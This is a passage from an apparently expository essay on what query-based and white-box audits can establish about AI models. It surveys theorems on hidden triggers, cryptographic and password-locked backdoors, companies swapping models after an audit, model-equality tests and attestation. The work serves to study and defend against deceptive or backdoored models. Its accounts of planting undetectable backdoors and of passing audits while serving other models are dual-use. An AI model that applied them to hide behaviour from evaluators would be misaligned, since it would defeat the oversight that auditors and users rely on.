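Adapting cannot improve these odds because, until the first hit, every answer is the one a safe model would give. The auditor could have got the same list of queries beforehand by running the strategy on a safe model. For m different queries, the chance of missing every time is (1 − ε)^m, the same as with random draws. In the running example, a 95% chance of detection would again take 2,995 queries.

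For the error bound, a fair coin again decides between a safe model and an unsafe one, which now has a random trigger set. With probability at least 1 − mε, the auditor never hits a trigger and can't tell which model is answering. The deployment risks of the two differ by εL on average. The two-model argument behind the passive bound then gives

expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε).

As with the passive bound, at least one model must cause an error this large.

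With 150 queries, the bound in the running example is 0.00025 × 0.85, or about 0.0002. The passive bound for the same number of samples was about 0.0215, about a hundred times as large. The adaptive bound is smaller because the unsafe models in the theorem are much less dangerous in use, so the difference does not mean that adaptive auditors do a hundred times better.

A set scattered at random with density ε takes up, on average, a share ε of any distribution chosen without knowledge of the set. This applies to the deployment distribution, so these models fail on about 0.1% of real requests, compared with 10% for the model in the running example. An auditor who reported zero risk without asking any questions would be off by only about 0.001 on average.

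Srivastava made a stronger claim in the first version of the paper, posted on 19 February 2026. Its abstract gave a worst-case error of at least δL/16 for fully adaptive querying if the deployment distribution covers a large enough domain. In the running example that is 0.00625, about 30 times the later figure. The revised text, dated 20 February, replaces the δ in that abstract with ε. Srivastava explains there that the hash construction cannot make triggers much more common in deployment than in testing. He concludes that a large gap between δ and ε requires a deployment environment with privileged information, and uses cryptography to construct one.

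### Restoring the larger bound

The larger bound does not need cryptography. The argument below is not Srivastava's, and no reviewer has checked it, but it changes only one step of his proof.

Suppose we draw the hash function first and let the deployment distribution depend on it, so that a share δ of deployment inputs falls in the hidden trigger set. Not knowing this distribution doesn't limit the auditor further, because Srivastava's adaptive evaluator has no access to deployment inputs anyway. The averaging argument that forced δ down to ε no longer applies, because it assumed a deployment distribution independent of the triggers. The risks of the safe and unsafe models now differ by δL for every hash function.

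Nothing has changed from the auditor's side. Each query still hits with probability ε, and with probability at least 1 − mε the answers are the same for both models. The rest of the proof carries over with δL in place of εL:

expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − mε).

For 150 queries in the running example, this is 0.025 × 0.85, or about 0.021, almost the same as the passive bound. The bound stays above δL/16 as long as mε is below three quarters, which here means fewer than 750 queries. The figure in the first abstract therefore holds in that range, under the added assumption about deployment. The bound applies even to an auditor with unlimited computing power, because the argument limits only the number of queries.

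The added assumption is that real use is linked to the model's triggers in a way the auditor can't guess. Suppose a company's product attaches the same long code to a tenth of its requests, and the model has learned to misbehave when the code is present. An auditor who has never seen the code is in roughly the position the proof describes. But an auditor who obtains some real requests, or learns how the product builds them, can test the code directly, so the bound no longer applies.

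Srivastava also asks whether adaptive strategies can beat random sampling on model classes less adversarial than his. The cutoff example shows that they can when the task is to locate the trigger set. But to choose questions well, the auditor needs some knowledge of the model's failures or of its real inputs, and Srivastava's construction provides neither.

### Rules that must hold on every input

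Some claims about a model cover every input, for example that it always adds correctly or never breaks a formal specification. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when a limited number of queries can support such a claim.

They represent the model as a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates that takes n bits as input and outputs a single bit, which is 1 if the model fails on that input. The auditor knows that the circuit has at most s gates and wants to estimate the number of failing inputs to within M, with probability at least two thirds. The auditor may choose queries adaptively and use randomness, but cannot look inside the circuit.

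Wu and colleagues prove that T queries are not enough whenever

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2).

The right-hand side is a quarter of the number of possible inputs. The theorem requires n to be large enough and s to be at least some constant multiple of n.

The proof again uses a coin toss to choose between two models. One never fails, and the other fails on 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place. As in the hash example, until the auditor sees a failure, they ask the same questions they would ask a model that never fails. Those T questions hit the failing interval with probability of about T(2M + 1)/2^n, which is at most a quarter. If they miss it, the auditor has seen the same answers from both models and has to give the same count for both. No number is within M of both 0 and 2M + 1, so the count is wrong for at least one of them. The chance of error is therefore at least ¾ × ½ =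 3/8, which is more than the one third allowed.

Suppose inputs are 50 bits long, about as much information as six characters of text, and the auditor accepts an error of 1,000 in the count. By the formula, even about 140 billion queries are too few to reach that accuracy reliably. With that many, the auditor could not reliably distinguish a perfect model from one that fails on 2,001 of the roughly 1.1 quadrillion possible inputs. Real prompts are much longer, so the number of possible inputs is far greater.

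But those failures are extremely rare. If the failing interval covers one input in a thousand, the theorem rules out only audits of up to 250 queries, and a few thousand random samples would very probably find a failure. Wu and colleagues stress that random sampling can estimate an average failure rate under a fixed distribution without any assumption about the model.

The circuit in the proof is also very simple. It only checks whether the input lies between two stored numbers, which takes a number of gates proportional to n. With 50-bit inputs, those two numbers take up 100 bits and describe the failures completely. A hundred yes-or-no answers can carry that much information, but even a few thousand may not be enough to find the two numbers.

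That would be true if each answer eliminated about half of the remaining possibilities, as in binary search. But in the 50-bit example, a query that finds no failure eliminates only the intervals that contain that input, which are at most 2,001 of about 1.1 quadrillion. Nearly every query gets the same answer whichever interval is the right one, so the auditor learns almost nothing from it. An auditor can therefore ask far more questions than there are bits in the model's description and still not find the failures.

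Wu and colleagues contrast this with a class of functions that is easy to certify. A parity function reports whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the auditor knows that the model computes some parity function and only needs to check that it is the right one, ten random tests will expose a wrong one with more than 99.9% probability. The auditor doesn't have to choose the inputs, because this kind of model cannot be wrong on only a few of them.

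Language models have no such guarantee. Wu and colleagues expect similar impossibility results to hold for neural networks, including the transformers used in current language models, but their proof covers only circuits. The theorem is also about the worst model in the class, so it is not evidence that training tends to produce models with hidden failing intervals.

In the 50-bit example, an auditor who already knew one failing input could find both ends of the interval in about 100 queries, using a binary search in each direction. A user's complaint could supply that input. Without such a lead, the auditor would probably not find a failing input in 140 billion queries.

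## Secret triggers, and what reading the code adds

In the hash example, one input in a thousand is a trigger, so an auditor will probably find a failure within 3,000 queries, even though choosing the questions carefully doesn't help. If triggers are rare enough, no auditor can ask enough questions to find one. Srivastava uses cryptography to describe a model that would almost certainly pass any query-based test but fails on every real request.

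His argument relies on a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a common example, because a computer can find the product at once but may take an impractically long time to recover the primes from it. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to reverse for anyone who knows a secret, called the trapdoor.

Each input to the model consists of two n-bit strings, x and π. The input is a trigger if f(π) = x, where f is a trapdoor function. The model contains the key that specifies f, so it can compute f(π) and compare the result with x. The deployment environment, such as a company's server that passes requests to the model, holds the trapdoor. The auditor has neither the key nor the trapdoor and sees only the model's answers.

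Under evaluation, x and π are independent random strings. Only one of the 2^n possible values of x equals f(π), so ε = 2^(−n). In deployment, the server picks x at random and uses the trapdoor to find a matching π. This requires f to be a permutation, so that every x has a matching π. Every request is therefore a trigger, so δ = 1. If a failure has loss 1, as in the running example, the deployment risk is 1, while the expected loss in testing is practically 0.

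The safe and unsafe models differ only on triggers, so an auditor has to submit one to tell them apart. Srivastava considers three ways to do this. The auditor could choose x and look for π, which means reversing f. It could choose π and compute x, which requires the key. Or it could guess, and m guesses succeed with probability at most m/2^n. Srivastava concludes that an auditor with realistic computing time can do only negligibly better than a coin toss.

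The proof holds only if the auditor cannot compute f. Otherwise the auditor could pick any π, compute x = f(π), submit the pair and see a failure on the first query. Srivastava notes that even a helper that computed f on request, without revealing the trapdoor, would break the theorem. The condition is unusual because cryptographers normally let everyone compute a trapdoor function and keep only the trapdoor secret.

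### A password is enough

The following objections are not Srivastava's, and no reviewer has checked them.

The server doesn't need the trapdoor. If it had the key instead, it could pick a random π and compute x from it. Because f is a permutation, this produces exactly the same distribution of requests. The trapdoor would matter only if someone else chose x, for example if x were the user's own message.

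The proof also has a gap. One-wayness means it is hard to find π for a random x, but an auditor can choose both x and π. RSA, a widely used trapdoor function, raises its input to a fixed power and takes the remainder after dividing by a large number. Since 1 to any power is 1, the pair (1, 1) is a trigger for every RSA key, and an auditor could submit it without knowing the key. This doesn't refute the theorem, which is only that some suitable function exists. But the function's values must also be unpredictable without the key, which one-wayness does not guarantee.

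The product in the earlier example, which attaches a long code to a tenth of its requests, produces a similar separation without cryptography. Suppose the code is a random 128-bit password at the start of the input, about as long as 20 random keyboard characters. Researchers train similar "password-locked" models to test auditing methods.

Each query tests only one possible password, so an auditor who made a billion queries a second for ten billion years would have about one chance in a trillion of finding the right one. The lower bound (δL/4)(1 − mε), which holds regardless of the auditor's computing power, therefore stays at about 0.025 for any feasible number of queries.

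Srivastava says his theorem holds "even with unlimited queries", but an auditor with limited computing time can make only a limited number. With literally unlimited queries, the auditor could try every input and expose either model.

Srivastava's model contains the key to f, so an auditor who reads the code and finds the key can compute f and make as many triggers as it likes. In the password example, the auditor can copy the password if the model stores it in readable form. But finding the check for a trigger could be difficult in a neural network, where the "code" is mostly billions of unlabelled numbers.

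### Three things a code reader may be unable to do

An auditor with the full code may be unable to activate the hidden behaviour, to notice that the model checks for triggers, or to tell the model from a clean one. These are separate problems. For example, websites often store passwords in a scrambled form, so anyone who reads a site's code can see that it checks passwords but cannot easily recover one.

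*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms that let someone with a secret key change a model's output. In the paper's example, a bank pays a contractor to train a model that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest contractor could later sell applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

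Goldwasser and colleagues first show that, if one-way functions exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier such that nobody without the key can efficiently find an input on which the original and altered models differ, even by reading the altered model's code. Seeing some backdoored inputs doesn't help an observer make new ones either, whereas a single intercepted request would reveal a password used as a trigger. But they don't try to hide the check for the trigger, so someone reading the code might well notice it.

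Their second result covers certain networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. They prove that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in such a network so that no efficient algorithm, even given the weights and training data, can tell it from a clean one. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices or planted cliques are hard to solve.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves a similar result for neural networks in general and for language models, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that any two of the same size that compute the same function look alike. The result also requires honest developers to obfuscate their models, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes this kind of obfuscation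 as still impractical.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that honest and backdoored models can be so close in total variation distance that an auditor could not reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The proof applies to deep networks with a fixed random first layer and certain restrictions on the later layers and inputs.

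Their backdoor gives the trainer pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find the pairs, but could not reliably tell whether the trainer had planted a backdoor. This danger is different from that of a language model that gives harmful answers when its input contains a password.

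An auditor who can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one can sometimes still make it fail. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that, in one of the one-hidden-layer constructions from 2022, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs stronger than the backdoor's. Finding them would not prove tampering, because an efficient auditor can't tell this model from a clean one.

None of these results on telling altered models from clean ones covers a language model trained in the usual way, where training adjusts every layer and nobody obfuscates the result. The theorems also compare the altered model with a known distribution of clean models, which an auditor of a large language model rarely has. The results therefore neither prove that backdoors in such models are undetectable nor provide a way to detect them.

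An auditor could also check the training process instead of the finished weights. In Goldwasser and colleagues' second result, the trainer follows the prescribed algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers. A client could supply those numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them correctly. Producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training itself. The method also assumes that the client can specify the training procedure, which is unrealistic if the client hired the trainer for its expertise.

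### When an auditor has a suspicious input

Judging one input may be easier than judging a whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyse this task in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker first chooses a function that gives yes-or-no answers. After learning a randomly drawn trigger, the attacker changes the function's answer on that trigger and may also change its answers on other inputs, provided the changes affect at most a share ε of all inputs. A defender then receives a complete description of a function and one input, and must decide whether that input is an activated trigger.

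A defender with unlimited computing power can take a small sample of other inputs, use the function's answers on them to predict its answer on the suspicious input, and compare the prediction with the actual answer. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If triggers are rare, most samples contain none, so the predictions reflect the original function.

The best possible defence fails with a probability roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, up to the 50% failure rate of guessing. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions under consideration can produce every possible pattern of answers. With ε = 0.001, reliable defence requires a VC dimension far below 1,000, and large neural networks have VC dimensions far above that.

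Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with realistic computing time can succeed whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. No efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, under cryptographic assumptions that include obfuscation.

The attacker in that game can write any function in the class. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that someone who can only insert examples into a model's training data has much less freedom. If training can teach a model the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it through the training data.

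Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker used one of two rules, each with a secret key, to decide which inputs were triggers. The easier rule depended on whether the number in a secret position was in the upper half of its range. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. The harder rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. On that rule, both the attacker's and the defender's models scored about 50%, no better than chance.

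This result is less reassuring for an auditor who distrusts the developer, because a developer can edit the weights directly. The defender also needs labelled triggers, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not supply them. A single trigger would reveal the password-locked model's secret, but an auditor without one might not know where to begin.

In another experiment, the defender had no labelled triggers and used the model's internals to search for strings that would produce a known malicious reply. When the trigger rule required up to eight strings to appear together, the defender needed at most about three times as many examples as a defender with correct labels. When it required ten, the most tested, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. An auditor who didn't know what malicious reply to look for would face a harder search.

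### Outcome indistinguishability

For a different auditing task, Dwork and colleagues prove that an auditor who can query a program may be able to run much stronger tests than one who sees only its past predictions. They study programs that predict probabilities, such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years. Nobody can observe the true probability, only whether the patient survives, so the researchers ask whether anyone could refute the predictions by looking at outcomes.

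In their example, a medical board receives a patient's file and an outcome. The outcome is either what really happened or the result of a simulated coin toss weighted by the program's prediction. The program satisfies outcome indistinguishability if no test in a chosen collection can distinguish the real outcomes from the simulated ones by more than a small margin.

The board can have four levels of access:

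- **No access:** the board sees only the file and the outcome.
- **Sample access:** the board also sees the program's prediction for that patient.
- **Oracle access:** the board can ask for predictions about any other patients.
- **Code access:** the board can read the program.

Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of survival, but the program predicts 30% for half of them and 70% for the rest. Suppose also that the board can't use its tests to tell from a patient's file which prediction the patient received. With no access, the board sees 50% survival in both the real and the simulated outcomes, so it finds nothing wrong. With sample access, it can count the patients who received a prediction of 70% and survived. They make up 25% of the real cases and 35% of the simulated ones, so the board can tell the two apart.

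Dwork and colleagues prove that the first two levels are essentially equivalent to existing fairness standards. No access corresponds to multi-accuracy, which requires the average prediction to be about right within every group in a chosen collection. Sample access corresponds to multi-calibration, which requires, for example, that about 70% of the people in each group who receive a prediction of 70% have the predicted outcome.

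Oracle access is strictly stronger than sample access, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. In the proof, the auditor uses the program's answers to easier questions to check its answers to harder ones. Suppose a program reports how many groups of four mutual friends there are in a social network. An auditor who can't count them directly can ask the program how many groups of three mutual friends there are among each person's friends, add up the answers and divide by four. If the result differs from the original answer, at least one of the program's answers is wrong.

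The advantage comes from choosing queries to suit the case being examined. If the board makes all its queries before seeing the case and keeps only a summary of limited length, a larger collection of sample-access tests can achieve the same results. If tests may use more computation for longer programs, code access is at least as strong as oracle access, because an auditor who has the program can run it.

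Dwork and colleagues argue that the gap between sample and oracle access is a scientific reason to give auditors at least query access to risk-prediction programs, such as those courts use, instead of only historical predictions.

Passing these tests does not rule out hidden behaviour. Suppose a program gives every patient the correct probability of survival, except that it predicts zero whenever a file contains a secret password. If real files almost never contain the password, the real and simulated outcomes have almost identical distributions, and the program passes at all four levels. A board member who read the code might notice the password check, but passing depends only on whether the board can tell real outcomes from simulated ones.

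The board also has real cases and their outcomes, which Srivastava's passive and adaptive evaluators lack. If a tenth of real files contained the password, a board with sample access would soon see patients survive after the program had put their chance of survival at zero.

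## When the audited company can change the answers

The calculations so far assume that the auditor tests the same model that users get. But a company could answer the audit with one model and then serve another. The auditor might later repeat some questions, so a careful company would pick a new model that gives the same answer to every audit question. The new model could behave differently on every other input.

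Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, study what an auditor can still establish about such a company. The auditor chooses the queries, and the model answers yes or no. The auditor knows the population the model will judge and the class of models the company might use, such as all linear classifiers, but not which model in the class it is. Yan and Zhang call an estimate manipulation-proof if it is within the allowed error ε_R for every model in the class that agrees with the answers given. These models form the version space.

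The property they audit is demographic parity, the difference in positive rates between two groups:

parity = P(yes | group A) − P(yes | group B).

A value of 0 means both groups get a yes equally often. Yan and Zhang note that their algorithm can also handle other properties of a model and its inputs, which would include deployment risk.

### Same answers, different parity

Suppose a bank's model decides on loans for 10,000 men and 10,000 women. The auditor asks about 1,000 random men and 1,000 random women, and the model approves 500 of each. The auditor reports a parity of 0, which is correct because the model approves exactly half of all the men and half of all the women.

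The bank then switches to a model that gives the same 2,000 answers but approves all the other men and rejects all the other women. It now approves 9,500 men and 500 women, so the parity is 0.9. The auditor's estimate, though accurate for the first model, was therefore not manipulation-proof.

The bank could not do this if it had to use a simple rule. If the auditor knows that the model approves everyone above some income cutoff, the auditor can narrow the cutoff to a small range by binary search, as in the earlier example about conversation length. Any cutoff that fits the answers must lie in that range, so the bank can only change its decisions for people whose incomes fall within it.

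### What manipulation-proof estimates cost

If the company answers honestly, random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε_R² queries. When both approval rates are near 50%, about 770 people from each group are enough to estimate parity to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The number of queries needed does not depend on the class of models.

A manipulation-proof estimate may need many more queries. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the requirement for random sampling as at most order ln|H|/ε_R² queries, where |H| is the number of models in the class. With that many queries, the sample gives roughly the right parity for every model in the class at once, so two models that agree on the sample must have similar parity. But if the population is 20,000 people and the bank may use any function, |H| is 2 to the power of 20,000,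 and the formula gives about 5.5 million queries.

The auditor could instead learn the whole model by choosing informative queries. For linear classifiers in d dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin, this takes order d log(1/ε_R) queries if the data are well behaved. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 30 queries when d = 10 and ε_R = 0.05, compared with 400 for 1/ε_R². The result is manipulation-proof because every model consistent with the answers makes nearly the same decisions as the real one.

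Learning the whole model may be more than the auditor needs, since two quite different models can have the same parity. Yan and Zhang therefore describe the audit as a game in which the auditor picks a query and an opponent picks the least helpful answer that some model in the class could give. For a version space V, the number of queries still needed is

Cost(V) = 0 if the parities in V span at most 2ε_R, and otherwise

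Cost(V) = 1 + min over queries x of (max over answers y of Cost(V after answer y to x)).

The auditor stops when the remaining parities span at most 2ε_R and reports the midpoint. No deterministic strategy needs fewer queries in the worst case. Yan and Zhang also prove that, under standard assumptions, even approximating this number closely is computationally intractable.

Their practical algorithm guesses the model, then looks for a short list of queries that would determine the parity if the company's answers matched the guess. If the answers match, the audit is finished; otherwise, the algorithm uses the mismatch to improve the guess. The number of queries is at most of order Cost(H), for the full class H, multiplied by the maximum number of wrong guesses and by factors that grow with the logarithms of the number of models and of possible inputs. In experiments with a fixed budget, this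 algorithm left less room for manipulation than random sampling or learning the model.

### Models that can fit any data

Godinot and colleagues ask what happens when the class is so flexible that knowing it hardly helps. They prove that if it contains every possible function, the parities in the version space span exactly

2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited).

In the bank example, this is 2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.8, so after the audit the bank can choose any model with a parity between −0.9 and 0.9.

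The proof compares two extreme models. Both give the recorded answers for the people in the audit. For everyone else, one outputs yes for all of group A and no for all of group B, and the other does the reverse. The class contains every function, so it includes both models, and no other pair in the version space differs more in parity. The span therefore depends only on how many people from each group the auditor asked about. An auditor who randomly picks the same number of people from each group does just as well, so no strategy, adaptive or not, can beat random sampling.

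Random sampling also takes a very large number of queries here. To get a manipulation-proof estimate within 0.05, the auditor would have to ask the model about 95% of the people in each group, or 19,000 of the 20,000 people. An auditor who doesn't know the model class has the same problem, because the model could then be any function.

Godinot and colleagues also study less flexible models, which store a "yes" for a limited number of inputs and answer "no" to all others. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and room to store 500, even the best choice of 300 queries left a range of about 1 in the model's possible parity values. With 100 queries, choosing them well was no better than random sampling once the model could store more than 70% of the inputs.

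To compare ordinary machine-learning models, they measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity. Take m inputs and label each one +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss, σ. For models h that also answer +1 or −1, the Rademacher complexity is

R = average over coin tosses of [max over h in the class of (1/m) × Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)].

It is 1 if the class always contains a model that matches the random labels perfectly, and close to 0 if even the best model does little better than guessing.

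The researchers tested 500 settings of linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees on three datasets about exam results, reoffending and income. The simulated auditor queried a random 10% of each dataset. On all three datasets, model classes with higher Rademacher complexity left more room for manipulation. For exam results and income, the possible parity values under the most flexible classes spanned a range of almost 2, the maximum.

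Models that predicted best on new data usually had low complexity and left little room for manipulation. But a dishonest company could choose a more flexible class without losing much accuracy. Switching from the most accurate setting to the most manipulable one reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case except decision trees and linear models on the exam data, the smallest dataset.

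Godinot and colleagues prove that no audit strategy is more efficient than random sampling for model classes that contain every function. For models that can memorise an audit set and still predict well elsewhere, they give only a lower bound on the room for manipulation, which does not show that random sampling is the best strategy. They tested no language models. Their conclusion that nobody can audit large models now in production more efficiently than by random sampling therefore goes beyond what they prove.

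A company with a language model might not even need a flexible class. It could save the auditor's questions and the answers in a table, answer repeated questions from it, and send all other requests to a different model. The rule of three would then no longer apply, because 3,000 clean answers would show only that those 3,000 inputs are safe.

These theorems concern a company that switches models after a single audit. An auditor who returns with new random questions can measure the new model, because the company cannot prepare answers to questions it has not seen. This works only if the company cannot tell the auditor's requests from those of ordinary users.

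### False answers during the audit

A company can also tamper with individual answers during the audit. Ajarra and Basu (2026) study this for two or more groups in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, and measure unfairness by the largest gap in positive rates between any two groups. They also aim to keep the auditor from learning enough to copy the model.

The auditor submits a cross-group query, which contains one person from each group. The company returns only the differences between the decisions. With two groups, the answer is 1 if only the person from group A gets a yes, −1 if only the person from group B does, and 0 if both get the same decision. The average answer equals the parity however the auditor pairs people, because averaging the differences gives the same result as subtracting one group's average decision from the other's.

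This protects the model only partly, since an answer of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions. If the model approves half of each group and the auditor pairs people at random, half of the queries will reveal both decisions.

A bias probe is a function that predicts the answers to cross-group queries. The algorithm, k-ALeBi, tracks all the probes that fit the answers so far. It draws cross-group queries at random and sends the company only those for which the remaining probes predict different answers.

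The number of queries depends on two measures of the complexity of the class of probes. The Daniely–Shwartz dimension, D, plays a similar role to the VC dimension but allows more than two possible answers. The multi-star number, s, is the size of the largest set of queries for which the class contains a baseline probe and, for each query in the set, another probe that differs from the baseline on that query alone. An auditor might have to check the queries in such a set one by one.

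Ajarra and Basu prove that, for a fixed, small probability of failure, any auditor needs at least on the order of max(D, min(s, 1/ε_R)) queries. Up to logarithmic factors, k-ALeBi needs at most on the order of min(s, D/ε_R). The term ε_R is the share of random cross-group queries that the learned probe may get wrong, so each parity gap could be off by up to 2ε_R. With D = 5, s = 50 and ε_R = 0.01, both expressions equal 50. If s is infinite, the lower bound expression equals 100 and the upper bound expression equals 500.

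In the version with manipulation, the company may falsify each answer with a probability of at most p, which must be below one half whatever happened earlier in the audit. The auditor replaces each query with a batch of similar ones and takes the most common answer. The batch size is

2 ln(2N/η) / (1 − 2β)²,

where N is the number of queries needed for an honest company and η is the allowed probability of failure. β bounds the chance that an answer in the batch is misleading, either because the company falsified it or because the similar query has a different true answer. It must also be below one half. With N = 100 and η = 0.05, each batch needs 47 queries if β is 0.2 and 415 if β is 0.4.

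Ajarra and Basu tested this on a linear model that predicts reoffending, with p = 0.4. Tampering raised the error in the fairness estimate only from 0.019 to 0.021. For a method that reconstructs the model first, tampering raised the error from 0 to 0.074.

The guarantee fails against a company that lies consistently. If the company answers the entire audit with a fairer model than the one it deploys, it may falsify every answer on which the two models differ, and similar questions will only produce answers consistent with the false ones. The guarantee also doesn't cover a company that switches models after the audit.

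### Testing whether the model has changed

An auditor can keep the answers from an audit and compare them with answers from the public service. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this comparison as a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. One set serves as the reference and can come from published parameters or from the same service at an earlier date. Companies may also change a model for ordinary reasons, such as quantising it (storing its parameters with less precision) to save money.

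Their test statistic estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions:

(average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two service answers) − 2 × (average similarity of one answer from each).

The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose two answers from the reference model match in 20 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but a reference answer and a service answer match in 15. The statistic is then 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10. If both sources have the same distribution of answers, the statistic is 0 on average. To find out how large the statistic can get by chance, the auditor repeatedly draws both sets of answers from the reference model.

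Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts, each asking a model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and about ten answers per prompt. At a 5% false-alarm rate, its median detection rate was 77.4% across several quantised and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 training examples. It almost always detected the replacement of the original by a different model, except within the Llama family, where it caught about 75% of some swaps.

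They then tested 31 services that nine companies offered in summer 2024, all based on Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published parameters, and some of these differed as much as a different model's answers would. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its services passed. The paper discloses his connection to the company and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

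Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5. They found 17 such services in use in 187 research papers, and tested 24 model offerings from three of them. Their main method was fingerprinting, in which they sent chosen questions to each offering and matched the answers against a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 offerings matched a different model from the one advertised. For example, two resellers' versions of GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. Matching a different model is evidence, but not proof, that the reseller substituted it for the advertised one.

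To measure the methods' error rates, Zhang and colleagues set up three honest services and three that secretly used another model. Fingerprinting missed 5% of the substitutions and raised false alarms in 3% of the honest cases. Gao and colleagues' test missed 18.67% and raised false alarms in 4.67%. Its miss rate was highest, at 21%, when one version of Gemini replaced another.

Benchmark scores can be a poor substitute for these tests. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% and GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%, so an auditor who checked only that benchmark could have mistaken one model for the other. On a mathematics competition, their scores were 3.3% and 14.4%.

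Substitution can also distort a safety audit. In tests with one jailbreak method, the official Gemini-2.5-flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. An auditor who tested the model through a reseller would have underestimated the official model's risk.

Passing an equality test shows only that the auditor found no difference on the tested prompts at that time. Suppose the company in the running example passes its audit with the safe model and then serves the unsafe one. A test with 25 random evaluation prompts has only a 2.5% chance of including a trigger. Without a trigger, the two models' answers have the same distribution, so no statistical test can tell them apart, however many answers the auditor collects for each prompt. The company might also recognise the auditor's account and send its requests to the audited model, so the test would pass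 even if every other user got a different model.

### What attestation would add

Attestation would give the auditor and users direct evidence of which model produced an answer. The company publishes a cryptographic hash of the audited model's parameters, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single parameter. It must then show that each answer came from a model with that hash.

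The company could attach a cryptographic proof to each answer, which anyone could check, showing that the answer came from the model it claims to run. In 2024, Gao and colleagues considered such proofs too slow for large language models, citing a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier.

Special hardware could avoid most of that computation. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot secretly alter the program running inside it. The chip uses a built-in key to sign a record of the program and data it has loaded, and the user's software compares this record with the published hash. Zhang and colleagues cite Cai and colleagues, who evaluate this approach for language-model services. Users still have to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip's design.

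If the company publishes the hash before it sees the auditor's questions, and users reject answers without valid attestation, the company can no longer choose a new model to fit the audit. In the bank example, random sampling would then be enough again, with about 1,540 queries instead of the 19,000 needed for a manipulation-proof estimate. Godinot and colleagues likewise suggest that regulators either demand certificates from companies or get more than black-box access.

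Attestation also has to cover everything around the model that affects its answers, such as filters and the system prompt (the standing instructions a company adds to each request). Otherwise the company could run the audited model for ordinary users but give the model different instructions.

Even complete attestation cannot show that a model is safe. If the auditor in the running example had tested the unsafe model itself and missed its triggers, that model would pass every attestation check.

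## Samples from real use: what they add without any look inside

An auditor who tests the unsafe model on real requests will soon come across its triggers. In the running example, one deployment input in ten is a trigger, so 29 random requests give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Reaching the same chance with random test inputs takes 2,995 of them. The auditor needs a way to recognise a failure in the model's answers, but not access to its parameters.

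The same requests also provide an estimate of the deployment risk. The auditor scores each answer from 0 to 1 and takes the average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent values strays from its expected value, says that for m requests

P(error above ε_R) ≤ 2e^(−2mε_R²).

Setting the right-hand side to η and solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(2/η) / (2ε_R²).

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, this comes to 738 requests. The formula doesn't contain ε, so the number of requests doesn't depend on how rare the triggers are in the test set. An error of at most 0.01 takes 18,445 requests, 25 times as many.

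These figures are cautious because they hold for every model. About 140 requests would be enough to estimate the risk of the unsafe model in the running example to within 0.05. A sample of 738 requests would contain about 74 failures and would usually give an estimate between 0.08 and 0.12.

Srivastava's white-box theorem combines deployment samples with a probe, but averaging the samples does not use the probe. When failures are visible in the answers, the samples alone remove the 1/ε barrier.

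### What averaging misses

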